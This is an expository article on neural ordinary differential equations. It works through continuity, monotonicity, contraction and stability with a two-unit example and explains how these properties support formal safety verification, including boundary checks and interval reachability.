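# Continuity, monotonicity, contraction and stability of neural ODEs, and what they show about model behaviour

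## What is a neural ODE, and what are the four properties?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation. A standard neural network passes an input through a fixed stack of layers. In a neural ODE, the network instead takes the current state and returns the direction and speed at which that state should move, and a numerical solver follows the motion for a set time. Researchers have used neural ODEs to classify images, to predict physical processes whose equations they only partly know, and as components of control systems.

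Testing covers a finite number of inputs, and a deployed model will receive others. Some users decide whether to use a model at all based on what can be said about its output on inputs nobody has tried. In the AIhub interview *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), the doctoral researcher Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed recalls that none of the operators of safety-critical robots he had dealt with would accept even small AI functions, because their machines work around people or critical infrastructure.

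A neural ODE is a dynamical system, so the many existing theorems about dynamical systems can help answer this question. Four properties come up often: continuity, monotonicity, contraction and stability. In *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, the abstract of his doctoral project, Sayed (2026) plans to analyse these properties and then use them for verification, which means proving that a model's outputs stay within stated limits. This is a plan, not evidence that the approach works.

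### Definitions and a two-unit example

Write x for the state, a list of n numbers. The input is the starting state x(0), the output is x(T), and in between the state obeys

dx/dt = f(x),

where f is a neural network. The function f is the vector field. (Many authors let f depend on t as well.) Kidger (2022), in *On Neural Differential Equations*, points out that a unique solution exists as long as f is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, and that neural networks typically satisfy this. Each starting state then leads to exactly one state at time T. The function that sends the start to the end is the flow map, and training a neural ODE means adjusting f until the flow map fits the data.

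Most of the theory relies on the Jacobian J(x), the n-by-n matrix of partial derivatives of f at the state x. If two copies of the model start a tiny displacement δ apart, δ evolves as dδ/dt = J(x(t)) δ, so J determines whether small differences grow, shrink or rotate.

A network with two units is enough to see all of this:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5 tanh(x₁) + 0.4 tanh(x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.2 tanh(x₁) + 0.3 tanh(x₂)

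In matrix form, the system is dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), where W has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.3). The −x term makes each unit decay towards zero, and the W tanh(x) term adds input from both units. The sign-flipped version replaces 0.4 with −0.4, so the second unit inhibits the first.

The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries d₁ and d₂, the slopes at x₁ and x₂. The Jacobian is then J = −I + WD, with rows (−1 + 0.5d₁, 0.4d₂) and (0.2d₁, −1 + 0.3d₂). Flipping the sign changes only the entry 0.4d₂, which becomes −0.4d₂. At the origin, both slopes equal 1. The eigenvalues of J, which are the growth rates along its natural directions, are then −0.3 and −0.9 for the original network and −0.6 ± 0.26i for the flipped one. Negative real parts mean decay, and the imaginary part means that the flipped network's state also rotates as it decays.

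When both networks start at (0, 1), x₂ in the original network falls while x₁ rises from zero to about 0.22 just before t = 2. Both then decay, and the state approaches the origin close to the line x₁ = 2x₂. In the flipped network, x₁ immediately goes negative and reaches about −0.2 around t = 1.6 before returning toward zero. This path is a spiral, but a plot would hardly show it because a full turn near the origin takes about 24 units of time, during which the distance to the origin shrinks more than a millionfold.

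Computers approximate these paths in steps. The simplest method, Euler's, holds the velocity fixed for a time h and moves in a straight line from x to x + h f(x). With h = 1 this gives x + f(x), the formula for one layer of a residual network, a widely used architecture in which every layer adds a correction to its input. (Residual networks usually have different weights in each layer, which corresponds to an f that changes with t.) In the original two-unit network, the velocity at (0, 1) is (0.305, −0.772), so an Euler step of length 0.1 from there lands on (0.03, 0.92). A single step of length 1 lands on (0.30, 0.23), whereas the true flow at t = 1 is near (0.19, 0.49). A residual layer and the neural ODE built from it are therefore related but different models, and *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) derives a formal bound on the gap between them.

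### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the term "neural ODE". In *Discrete- Vs. Continuous-Time Nonlinear Signal Processing of Cu Electrodissolution Data*, Ricomartínez, Krischer and Kevrekidis (1992) set out to model copper dissolving in phosphoric acid with a neural network. As the experimenter varies the applied potential, the reaction passes from a steady rate to oscillations, then to apparent chaos, and back to simple oscillations. A network built around a simple integrator scheme could reproduce that sequence, while networks that predicted the next sample from the previous ones often could not, because they moved in discrete jumps. In *Identification of Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, Farber, Lapedes and colleagues describe the same method in general terms, putting the network inside a training algorithm that mimics a numerical solver.

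Deep learning researchers reached the same idea starting from residual networks. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, the mathematician Weinan E (2017) suggested fitting the flow map itself to data, partly because constraints are easier to impose on a continuous system. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) asked which weights keep such a system from amplifying small errors.

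*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) turned the topic into a field. Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks of a small image classifier with a black-box ODE solver. On MNIST, a standard and easy set of handwritten digits, the resulting model had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network, and used 0.22 million parameters rather than 0.60 million. Sayed writes in an abstract that neural ODEs outperform classical networks in image recognition, but Kidger, who wrote the first survey of the field, advises against using them for this and expects standard networks to do better. Their provable properties are probably a better reason to use neural ODEs as classifiers than their accuracy is.

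### Time as depth, and time as time

*Continuous-Time Modelling of Black Hole Binary Evolution with Neural ODEs* (2026) notes that the variable t can represent either an auxiliary depth parameter or real physical time.

In a classifier, time represents depth. Kidger's example starts with a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers. The neural ODE changes this starting state until time T, and a simple read-out then turns the final state, x(T), into probabilities for "cat" and "dog". T is a design choice, and the halfway point doesn't correspond to anything in the world. The read-out uses only x(T).

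In a model of a process, t is real time. Every intermediate state is a prediction, and the user may well run the model past the times in the training data. Kidger also describes a classical predator–prey model in which small neural networks correct the textbook equations, so the vector field comes partly from theory and partly from data. Controllers also belong in this category. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that computes sets containing a model's possible states, and reports tests on benchmarks of both kinds, classification as well as control and dynamical systems.

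The distinction matters because the same theorem has different implications for each use. A proof that every trajectory eventually settles at one point is useful for a model of a chemical reactor, if the reactor really does settle, but it applies to the reactor only as far as the learned model is accurate. For a classifier, the proof is useless by itself because the output is read at a finite time T. If T were very long, the property would be harmful, because cats and dogs would end up at nearly the same point. For a controller, the property has to hold for the whole loop of controller and machine, and proving it for the controller alone is generally not enough.

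### The four properties

**Continuity** means that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output at a fixed T. Haber and Ruthotto call a network with this property well-posed, and regard it as a necessary condition for generalising to new data. It lets a user conclude that an untried input close enough to a tried one will get nearly the same output, but continuity alone doesn't determine how close the inputs must be. For example, a single unit with dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) has resting points at 0 and about ±1.9, and states near 0 move away from it. Inputs of 0.001 and −0.001 end up about 3.8 apart by T = 15. The flow map is still continuous there, but it is extremely steep, so a continuity guarantee is useful only if it includes a numerical bound, such as a Lipschitz constant.

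**Monotonicity** here means order preservation. If one starting state is at least as large as another in every coordinate, it remains so as both evolve. Two runs can therefore bound infinitely many inputs, since every input between a lower and an upper corner has an output between the outputs of those corners. The original two-unit network is monotone because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are never negative, so raising one unit never lowers the other's rate of change. At t = 1, the origin has stayed fixed and (0, 1) has moved to about (0.19, 0.49), so every start on the segment between them ends between those two results in each coordinate. The flipped network sends (0, 1) to about (−0.18, 0.46), and the two-run bound fails because the first coordinate is now below the origin's.

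**Contraction** means that the distance between any two trajectories, measured in a stated norm, shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct) for some rate c > 0. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) treats it as incremental exponential stability, which is stability between trajectories, and notes that it extends without extra conditions to systems whose vector field changes over time. For a user, this means that an error in the input fades at a known rate, whatever the input is.

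Contraction can erase the differences that a classifier needs, as Haber and Ruthotto illustrated with three tanh networks of two units and ten identical layers each. They fed in the points (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) and (0, 0.5). One weight matrix drove the points apart, and the first two, which had started close together, moved in opposite directions. Another pulled all the points towards the origin. That network is robust to noise, but in a deep version the differences between inputs vanish, and so does the training signal. The matrix they preferred rotated the points and roughly preserved the distances between them. A classifier's contraction rate therefore has to be low enough to leave the classes distinguishable at time T.

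**Stability** concerns an equilibrium, a state at which f is zero. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) contrasts this classical notion, which concerns sets around a given equilibrium, with contraction, which concerns how neighbouring states behave relative to each other. For a time-invariant system, contraction is the stronger property because it implies a single equilibrium to which all trajectories converge. The one-unit example above has two stable equilibria, so it does not contract. A user can conclude from stability where the model ends up in the long run, but only for starts inside the region of attraction, the set of states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium. Finding the extent of this region is often the hard part. *Learning Locally Stable Neural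 ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) builds models for which one can derive both the stability and the region.

### What "monotone" means

The literature uses the same word for three different things, so a reader moving between papers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about another.

In work on dynamical systems, "monotone" usually means order-preserving. *Shaping Pulses to Control Bistable Biological Systems* (2014) defines monotone systems as those that preserve a partial order in starting states and input signals. *Monotone Control Systems* gives a test for monotonicity that uses only the vector field, without solving the equation.

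In optimisation, an operator F is strongly monotone if (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is at least c|x − y|² for some c above zero and all pairs x, y. This condition is unrelated to preserving order. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) states that a vector field f contracts in the ordinary Euclidean distance exactly when −f is strongly monotone. The sign-flipped network meets this condition, although its flow does not preserve order. Its weight matrix stretches no vector by a factor of more than 0.65, and tanh never increases a distance, so −f is strongly monotone with c = 0.35. The flow of the single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) does preserve order, because trajectories of a one-dimensional flow cannot overtake each other. But its −f is not a monotone operator, since nearby states on either side of 0 move apart.

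Monotonicity also has an everyday sense, in which some quantity only goes down along a trajectory. Stability proofs use such quantities. Both versions of the two-unit network have a simple one, the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Suppose |x₁| is larger. The decay term pulls x₁ towards zero with strength |x₁|, and the two tanh terms can push it away with strength at most 0.5|x₁| + 0.4|x₁|, whatever the sign of the 0.4. If |x₂| is larger, the second row of W leaves an even bigger margin. So the larger of the two shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.1t) from any starting state. This proves that both networks settle at the origin, and we don't have to solve either equation to show it.

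## What does continuity guarantee, and what does it rule out?

### One input, one output

A continuity guarantee requires each input to have exactly one output, which a Lipschitz vector field ensures. By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, if f is continuous in t and globally Lipschitz in x, meaning that a single constant L satisfies |f(t, x) − f(t, y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all states x and y and all times t, then each initial state has a unique solution that exists for all time.

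The equation dx/dt = 2√|x| violates the Lipschitz condition because the square root is infinitely steep at 0. A state that starts at 0 can stay there forever, or stay until any time a and then follow x = (t − a)², which also satisfies the equation. The output at T = 1 could therefore be any number from 0 to 1. Euler's method would return 0 without revealing that other solutions exist. Starting from 0.000001, the solution is unique and reaches about 1.002, so changing the input by one millionth can change the computed output by about 1.

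Most common layers are globally Lipschitz. The weights of a linear or convolutional layer limit how much it can stretch distances, tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) have slopes of at most 1, and a stack of Lipschitz layers is also Lipschitz. The kink in ReLU is not a problem, as Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) note in *Augmented Neural ODEs*. Many implementations imitate separate layers with weights that jump from one value to another as t increases, and these jumps are not a problem either. Kuehn and Kuntz (2023) handle them in *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* by requiring a solution to satisfy the integrated form of the equation.

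Layers that multiply parts of the state by each other, such as many gated layers and dot-product attention, are usually only locally Lipschitz. They have a Lipschitz constant on every bounded region, but it grows with the region. Solutions are still unique for as long as they exist, but they may not exist all the way to time T. For example, dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution x(t) = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. To guarantee a solution up to T, one must also show that trajectories stay in a bounded region.

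### How far apart two outputs can get

The same constant L gives a numerical bound, known as Gronwall's. Start two copies of the model at x(0) and y(0), and let r(t) be the distance between them. This distance grows no faster than the difference between the two velocities, so dr/dt ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ Lr. It follows that r(t)exp(−Lt) never increases, and therefore

r(T) ≤ exp(LT) r(0).

For the two-unit example, we measure distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences (the maximum norm). L is then the largest possible sum of absolute values along a row of the Jacobian. The first row's sum is |−1 + 0.5d₁| + 0.4d₂, which approaches 1.4 when x₁ is very large and x₂ is 0. The second row's sum never exceeds 1.2. So L = 1.4, and at T = 1 an input difference can grow by a factor of at most exp(1.4), or about 4.06. At T = 5 the bound is about 1,100.

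The runs from (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the previous section moved closer together instead, from 1 apart to 0.49 apart by t = 1. Most of the discrepancy between the bound and the actual distance comes from the diagonal of the Jacobian. Each unit has a decay term of −1, which pulls trajectories together, but taking the absolute value turns it into +1. Gronwall's bound is therefore the same for dx/dt = −x and dx/dt = x, since both have L = 1. It is exact for dx/dt = x but much too loose for dx/dt = −x. The logarithmic norm, introduced in the section on contraction, keeps the sign and replaces 4.06 with about 0.9.

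Restricting the bound to a smaller region helps less. Trajectories of the two-unit network that start with both coordinates between −1 and 1 stay in that box, where L is about 1.19, but this only lowers the factor at T = 1 to 3.29. Users of large networks rarely know the true L, so they often combine the constants of the separate parts. Here that means adding 1 for the decay term and 0.9 for W tanh(x), which gives L ≤ 1.9 and a factor of 6.69.

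Training a model to have a smaller L tightens the guarantee, but the guarantee is so loose that there is little reason to expect actual behaviour to follow it. *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) kept L small by using convolutional layers that cannot stretch distances, and tested the models on images altered to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy under the milder setting of one attack was 50.8%, against 49.2% for an ordinary neural ODE. Under the stronger setting, it was 11.4%, against 12.6% for the ordinary model.

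Gronwall's argument also applies with time reversed. Reversing time replaces f by −f, which has the same L, so the distance between two trajectories can't shrink faster than exp(−LT). In the two-unit network, two trajectories must be at least 0.247 times as far apart at T = 1 as they were at the start. So trajectories can approach each other indefinitely, but they never meet.

### What a flow cannot do

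The flow map is therefore a homeomorphism, which means that it is continuous, it sends different inputs to different outputs, every state is the output of some input, and its inverse is continuous. Dupont and colleagues prove this using only Gronwall's bound and the fact that the equation can be solved backwards from the output. A homeomorphism can bend, stretch and squeeze the input space, but it cannot tear it or glue parts of it together.

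In one dimension, a neural ODE cannot represent even the function that sends x to −x. The trajectories from −1 to 1 and from 1 to −1 would have to meet at some moment, which uniqueness of solutions forbids. When Dupont and colleagues trained a one-dimensional flow to swap these two points, it sent every input to zero, the best fit available to it. A single residual layer, x + f(x), can represent the function exactly with f(x) = −2x, because it moves each point in one jump and the two points never have to share a position.

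Some residual networks lack this freedom. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, studied networks whose corrections f have a Lipschitz constant below 1, which makes each layer invertible. They trained one to negate numbers between −10 and 10 and got a mean squared error of 33.39, roughly the same as the error from always answering zero (about 33.3).

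Kuehn and Kuntz prove that, in higher dimensions, the flow of a differentiable f also preserves orientation. It can rotate the plane by half a turn, which sends x to −x, but it cannot reflect it. This restriction matters little in practice because a linear read-out after the flow can flip a sign.

A disc inside a ring is a harder case. A two-dimensional neural ODE with a linear read-out cannot give values below a threshold on the disc and above it on the whole ring. The ring's inner edge bounds a larger disc that contains the small one. The flow map sends the edge of this larger disc to the edge of its image, and the inside to the inside. Any straight line through the image of a point in the small disc must therefore leave the larger disc's image on both sides, at two points that came from the ring. Because the read-out is linear, its value at the inner point lies between its values at those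 two points. If the whole ring is above the threshold, the inner point is too.

So every model of this kind misclassifies some point of the disc or the ring, however well it scores on a test set. Kuehn and Kuntz extend the result to models with linear layers before and after the flow, as long as the flow has no more dimensions than the input.

A neural ODE can fit its training data and still have this problem. Dupont and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a disc of radius 0.5 and 2,000 from a ring between radii 1 and 1.5. Their two-dimensional neural ODE eventually fit these points because the flow could push the disc out through gaps between samples of the ring. A plot of its predictions over the whole plane showed that it generalised poorly. When they left a slice of the plane out of the training data, the loss on that slice stayed well above the training loss. The model must fail somewhere,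 but its average error can still be low because the passage through the ring can be arbitrarily thin.

*Universal Approximation Property of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Teshima, Tojo and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction in general terms. Earlier theorems had shown that neural ODEs can approximate continuous maps with small average error, which still allows large errors on a small region. The paper proves a worst-case version, which is the kind needed for untried inputs. Its proof covers a large class of smooth invertible maps, but not all continuous maps.

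### Adding dimensions

Dupont and colleagues fix this by appending zeros to the input and solving the equation in the larger space, which they call an augmented neural ODE. For the disc and ring, one extra coordinate a is enough. If the original coordinates stay fixed and da/dt = 0.75² − |x|², then at T = 1, a is at least 0.31 on the disc and at most −0.43 on the ring, so a read-out can separate them using only the sign of a. The flow in three dimensions is still a homeomorphism, but it moves the disc and ring apart along a, so the disc doesn't have to pass through the ring.

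Augmentation also helped on images in Dupont and colleagues' 2019 experiments, which compared models with equal numbers of parameters over five runs. Test accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 83.5% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At a training loss of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the solver evaluated f about 50 times with augmentation and 100 times without it. The augmented models were still slower than residual networks, and adding too many dimensions (such as 100 channels on MNIST) made them worse. Chen and colleagues' earlier MNIST classifier did better than Dupont and colleagues' models with or without augmentation, probably in part because it applied ordinary convolutions first. Dupont and colleagues regard these convolutions as a hidden form of augmentation because they increase the number of channels.

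Zhang and colleagues generalise the lifting trick to show how many extra dimensions are enough. For any network F with p inputs and r outputs, they append r zeros to the input x, keep the first p coordinates fixed and move the others with velocity F(x). At T = 1 the added coordinates equal F(x), and a linear layer reads them out. A model with a single output therefore needs at most one extra dimension. If the target is an invertible map on p dimensions and there is no read-out, a state with 2p dimensions is enough. The second half of the state stores the direction each point has to travel, which keeps apart paths that would otherwise collide.

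Kuehn and Kuntz turn the first construction into an exact statement that n + q dimensions can represent any continuous function from n inputs to q outputs. They also show that without augmentation, no output can have a peak, a valley or any other point where its gradient is zero if f is differentiable, the linear layers have full rank and there are no more outputs than flow dimensions. Models that meet these conditions cannot approximate every continuous function, even on a bounded region.

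*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) proves that models built from flow maps can approximate any continuous function uniformly on bounded regions. The survey *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes many of the approximation theorems to augmentation, and argues that exact representation is often clearer to study than approximation.

These theorems prove that augmentation removes the topological limit, but not that training will find a good flow or that the flow will have a small L. In the construction with F, the differential equation does almost none of the computation, because F is already the function we want to compute.

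### Checking only the boundary

The property that keeps the disc inside the ring is useful for verification. Suppose the inputs form a box and the question is whether all outputs lie in some safe set. If the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, then it is enough to check the outputs of the box's faces:

1. Let y be the output of a point inside the box. Any line through y leaves the set of outputs on both sides, because that set is bounded.
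2. The two exit points lie on the boundary of the set of outputs, so they came from faces of the box and are safe.
3. Since y lies on the segment between them and the safe set is convex, y is safe too.

A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so four faces cover a square and 24 cover a box in 12 dimensions.

The argument fails if the safe set has a hole. Suppose the two-unit network can start anywhere in the box with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and a final state is safe if at least one coordinate is 0.2 or more in absolute value. The origin is a fixed point, and every point on the faces starts at distance 1 from it. By the backward version of Gronwall's bound, these points are still at least 0.247 away at T = 1, so all the faces pass the check. But the origin is also in the box, and it stays in the hole. The same problem arises for a robot with an obstacle in the middle of its permitted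 area.

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, extended this method from ordinary differential equations to neural networks. They require the safe set to be simply connected, which means that any closed loop in the set can shrink to a point without leaving it. This excludes holes in the plane but not in three dimensions, where a thick hollow shell is simply connected and the argument still fails for it. Convexity is the safer condition, and the safe sets in their neural ODE experiments are convex.

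Checking only the faces of the input box saves work because verification tools cannot compute the exact set of outputs. They compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it, and the excess grows with the size of the input set. The usual remedy is to cut the inputs into small pieces. Dividing each side into k parts gives kⁿ pieces for a full n-dimensional box and 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ for its faces. On a small invertible network with two inputs, Liang and colleagues needed 10,000 pieces for the full square and 400 for its edges. The faces give fewer pieces only when k is larger than 2n, so in high dimensions the saving depends on a very fine subdivision.

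The follow-up, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023), reports full timings for a two-dimensional neural ODE that models a spiral:

| | Full square | Edges only |
|---|---|---|
| Time without subdivision | 3.3 s (not proved) | 29.9 s (not proved) |
| Pieces in the successful attempt | 49 | 16 |
| Total time, all attempts | 1,856 s | 516 s |

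Checking the edges took nine times as much computation at first, and took less overall only because it needed less subdivision. In a second test, on a 12-dimensional neural ODE that models a controlled cart and pole, checking the full box without subdivision failed, but checking its faces succeeded. The face check took about 7,400 seconds for inputs that varied by only 0.001 in each direction. These are small models, and boundary checking still takes more computation as the dimension grows. It can be combined with other ways of bounding the outputs, including the interval methods in the next section.

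A linear read-out after the flow causes no problem, because the final states whose read-out lies in a convex set themselves form a convex set. Augmentation does cause a problem, because the inputs of an augmented model occupy a flat slice of the larger space. Every point of that slice is a boundary point, so there are no interior points that can be left unchecked. In the flow that lifted the disc out of the ring, the extra coordinate at T = 1 is 0.31 along the edge of the disc and 0.56 at its centre. If the safe limit is 0.5, the whole edge is within the limit but the centre exceeds it.

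## When does a neural ODE preserve order, and what does that make easy to bound?

Bounds from continuity apply to almost every neural ODE, but they are usually far too loose. Fewer models preserve order. For those that do, two runs of the model give the exact range of each output coordinate over a box of inputs.

### The test

A flow preserves order exactly when every off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero or positive at every state. This is the Kamke–Müller condition, and *Multiequilibria analysis for a class of collective decision-making networked systems* (2017) states it for any continuously differentiable f on an open convex domain. Under this condition, raising the value of one unit never lowers another unit's rate of change. *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* explains that these systems are called "cooperative"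 because each species promotes the others.

The proof looks at the moment when two trajectories are about to lose their order. Suppose x starts at or below y in every coordinate. For the order to break, some coordinate i of y has to drop below the same coordinate of x. Just before that happens, xᵢ = yᵢ, and xⱼ ≤ yⱼ for every other j. The difference between the two velocities in coordinate i is then

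fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x) = Σ (average of ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ between x and y) × (yⱼ − xⱼ), summed over j ≠ i.

The term for j = i is missing because yᵢ − xᵢ is zero. Every remaining term is a product of two numbers that are zero or positive, so yᵢ rises at least as fast as xᵢ and cannot fall below it. (The two velocities could be equal, which leaves a gap in the argument. Adding a small constant to every velocity of y closes it, and the constant can then shrink to zero.)

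The condition is also necessary. If ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ is negative at some state, we can start one copy of the model there and another with xⱼ slightly higher. Both copies start with the same xᵢ, but the second copy's xᵢ immediately falls below the first's.

The condition doesn't restrict the Jacobian's diagonal entries, so a unit can decay at any rate. ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks, but *A Robust Stability Condition for Subhomogeneous Cooperative Time-delay Systems* (2013) gives a version of the condition that doesn't use derivatives: if a ≤ b and aᵢ = bᵢ, then fᵢ(a) ≤ fᵢ(b). For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, the flow map is the matrix exp(At). *Multi-objective Herglotz' variational principle and cooperative Hamilton-Jacobi systems* (2021) states that exp(At) has no negative entries at any t ≥ 0 exactly when A has no negative entries off the diagonal.

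The original two-unit network passes this test (see the first section), but the sign-flipped version fails it at every state because its entry −0.4d₂ is always negative.

Some models fail the condition only because of the coordinates they are written in. If two units inhibit each other, replacing x₂ by −x₂ makes both entries positive, and the flow preserves order in the new coordinates. *Analysis of a reduced model of epithelial-mesenchymal fate determination in cancer metastasis* (2019) gives a test for when such a change of signs exists. Each nonzero off-diagonal entry is drawn as a link between two units and labelled with its sign, which must be the same at every state. If every closed loop of links has an even number of minus signs, such a change exists. The flipped network has one loop, in which unit 1 excites unit 2 and unit 2 inhibits unit 1. This loop has one minus sign, so no change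 of signs works.

### Two runs for a whole box

When a flow preserves order, every output from an input box lies between the outputs from its lowest and highest corners. To bound the outputs, we only have to run the model from these two corners, not all 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional box.

In the original two-unit network, the corner (1, 1) of the box with both coordinates between −1 and 1 moves to about (0.74, 0.57) by t = 1. Since tanh is an odd function, (−1, −1) moves to about (−0.74, −0.57). Every start in the box therefore ends with x₁ within 0.74 of zero and x₂ within 0.57. The two corners reach these limits, so no smaller box contains all the outputs. The Gronwall factor of 3.29 for this box only guaranteed that two outputs differ by at most 6.6 in either coordinate, while the true maximum is 1.48.

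The output box can still include states that the model never reaches. The state (0.74, −0.57) is one of its corners, but only the input (1, 1) gives x₁ = 0.74, and that input gives x₂ = 0.57. A box cannot represent which values of x₁ occur with which values of x₂.

The two-run bound still holds for augmented models, for which the boundary check in the previous section failed. The added coordinates start at zero in both corners.

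### Where order preservation is realistic, and what it costs

Requiring order preservation makes sense when someone already knows the direction of every influence. For example, a pharmacologist may be confident that, over the doses in use, more of a drug never lowers the response. *Is my system of ODEs k-cooperative?* (2020) lists neuroscience, systems biology and chemistry as fields that use cooperative systems. The model of traffic at road junctions in *On monotonicity of FIFO-diverging junctions* (2018) passes the test after a change of coordinates. A predator–prey model fails because more prey leads to more predators, which leads to less prey, the same negative loop as in the flipped network. The condition is a poor fit for an image classifier, because there is no reason why brightening a pixel should never lower any of the numbers that the model computes from the picture.

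The vector field f(x) = −Dx + N(x) satisfies the condition by construction if D is a diagonal matrix of decay rates and N is a network with nonnegative weights and increasing activation functions. N's Jacobian then has no negative entries, and D affects only the diagonal, so the off-diagonal entries of f's Jacobian are nonnegative. The original two-unit network has this form.

Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020), in *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, used nonnegative weights to learn monotone dynamics from data. Their models predict the next state from earlier ones in discrete time, where the condition is stricter because the diagonal entries must also be nonnegative. They also proved that a network with nonnegative weights and only ordinary ReLU units computes a convex function, which can curve upwards but not downwards. Adding units that take a minimum instead of a maximum removes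 this limit.

They tested the method on simulated data from a 20-dimensional model of two cooperating populations and a 21-dimensional model of a biochemical circuit. The table shows the size of the error relative to the true state after 3,500 predicted steps:

| Training | Populations, from last state | Populations, from last 100 states | Circuit, from last state | Circuit, from last 100 states |
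|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.41 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 0.04 |
| Monotonicity | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Monotonicity and stability | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Monotonicity helped in three of the four comparisons and made the error more than four times larger in the other. Most of the improvement on the population model came from the stability constraint.

These models also can't support the two-run bound. Wang and colleagues worried that strict sign constraints would make training settle on poor solutions, so they added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by learned factors. The trained models then occasionally violated monotonicity. That may be fine for prediction, but the bound needs monotonicity to hold everywhere in the region of interest.

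The constraint also limits which motions a model can learn. An order-preserving flow in the plane can't spiral as the flipped network does. Under a slightly stronger condition, Hirsch's theorem rules out attracting cycles in any dimension.

The limits on input–output functions are easier to avoid, at least in principle. For example, the tent-shaped function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. It equals min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0), the difference of two increasing functions. An order-preserving neural ODE can hold x fixed and compute each increasing function in its own added coordinate, and a linear read-out can subtract them. The resulting bound is looser, though. Over all x from 0 to 2, each added coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, so the two-run bound on their difference is −1 to 1, while the true range is 0 to 1.

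### When influences have both signs

Most trained networks have off-diagonal entries of both signs. Mixed monotonicity recovers a two-corner bound for them by running both corners together in one larger system. The idea is to split f into an increasing part and a decreasing part. A decomposition function g(x, x̂) does this with two copies of the state, and it must satisfy three conditions:

- gᵢ does not decrease when any xⱼ with j ≠ i increases.
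- gᵢ does not increase when any x̂ⱼ increases.
- g(x, x) = f(x).

Write ℓ for the lower corner of the moving box and u for the upper corner. The bounding system has 2n dimensions:

dℓ/dt = g(ℓ, u)

du/dt = g(u, ℓ)

No trajectory escapes the box, by a first-contact argument. Suppose a trajectory x is inside the box and touches its lower side in coordinate i, so that xᵢ = ℓᵢ. Then fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(x, x) ≥ gᵢ(ℓ, x) ≥ gᵢ(ℓ, u), so xᵢ moves up at least as fast as ℓᵢ does. The same argument applies to the upper side.

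*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) applies the idea to systems controlled by a neural network. It combines a decomposition function for the system with bounds on the controller from an existing neural network verifier.

For a general neural ODE, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find a reachable tube, a region that contains every state the model can visit between time 0 and T from the given inputs.
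2. Bound each off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian over the tube. The version in *TIRA* (2019), a toolbox for computing boxes around reachable sets, needs no bounds on the diagonal entries.
3. Build g. Where the interval for ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ is mostly positive, let fᵢ take xⱼ from the first copy of the state. Where it is mostly negative, take x̂ⱼ from the second copy. If the interval includes both signs, add a correction α(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ), with α just large enough to cancel the entries of the wrong sign.
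4. Integrate the bounding system from the corners of the input box.

The corrections in step 3 can make the bounds much looser. If a Jacobian entry ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, then α = 0.1, and the entry can widen the box as fast as a constant entry of 0.5 would. Tight Jacobian bounds therefore matter, but they are harder to get when f has several layers, because multiplying the layers' intervals widens them. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, addresses the same problem in ordinary layered networks. Bounding the whole network at once gives a wide Jacobian interval, but going layer by layer discards the dependence between each layer's inputs. Neither is always better, so he bounds every run of consecutive layers and intersects the results.

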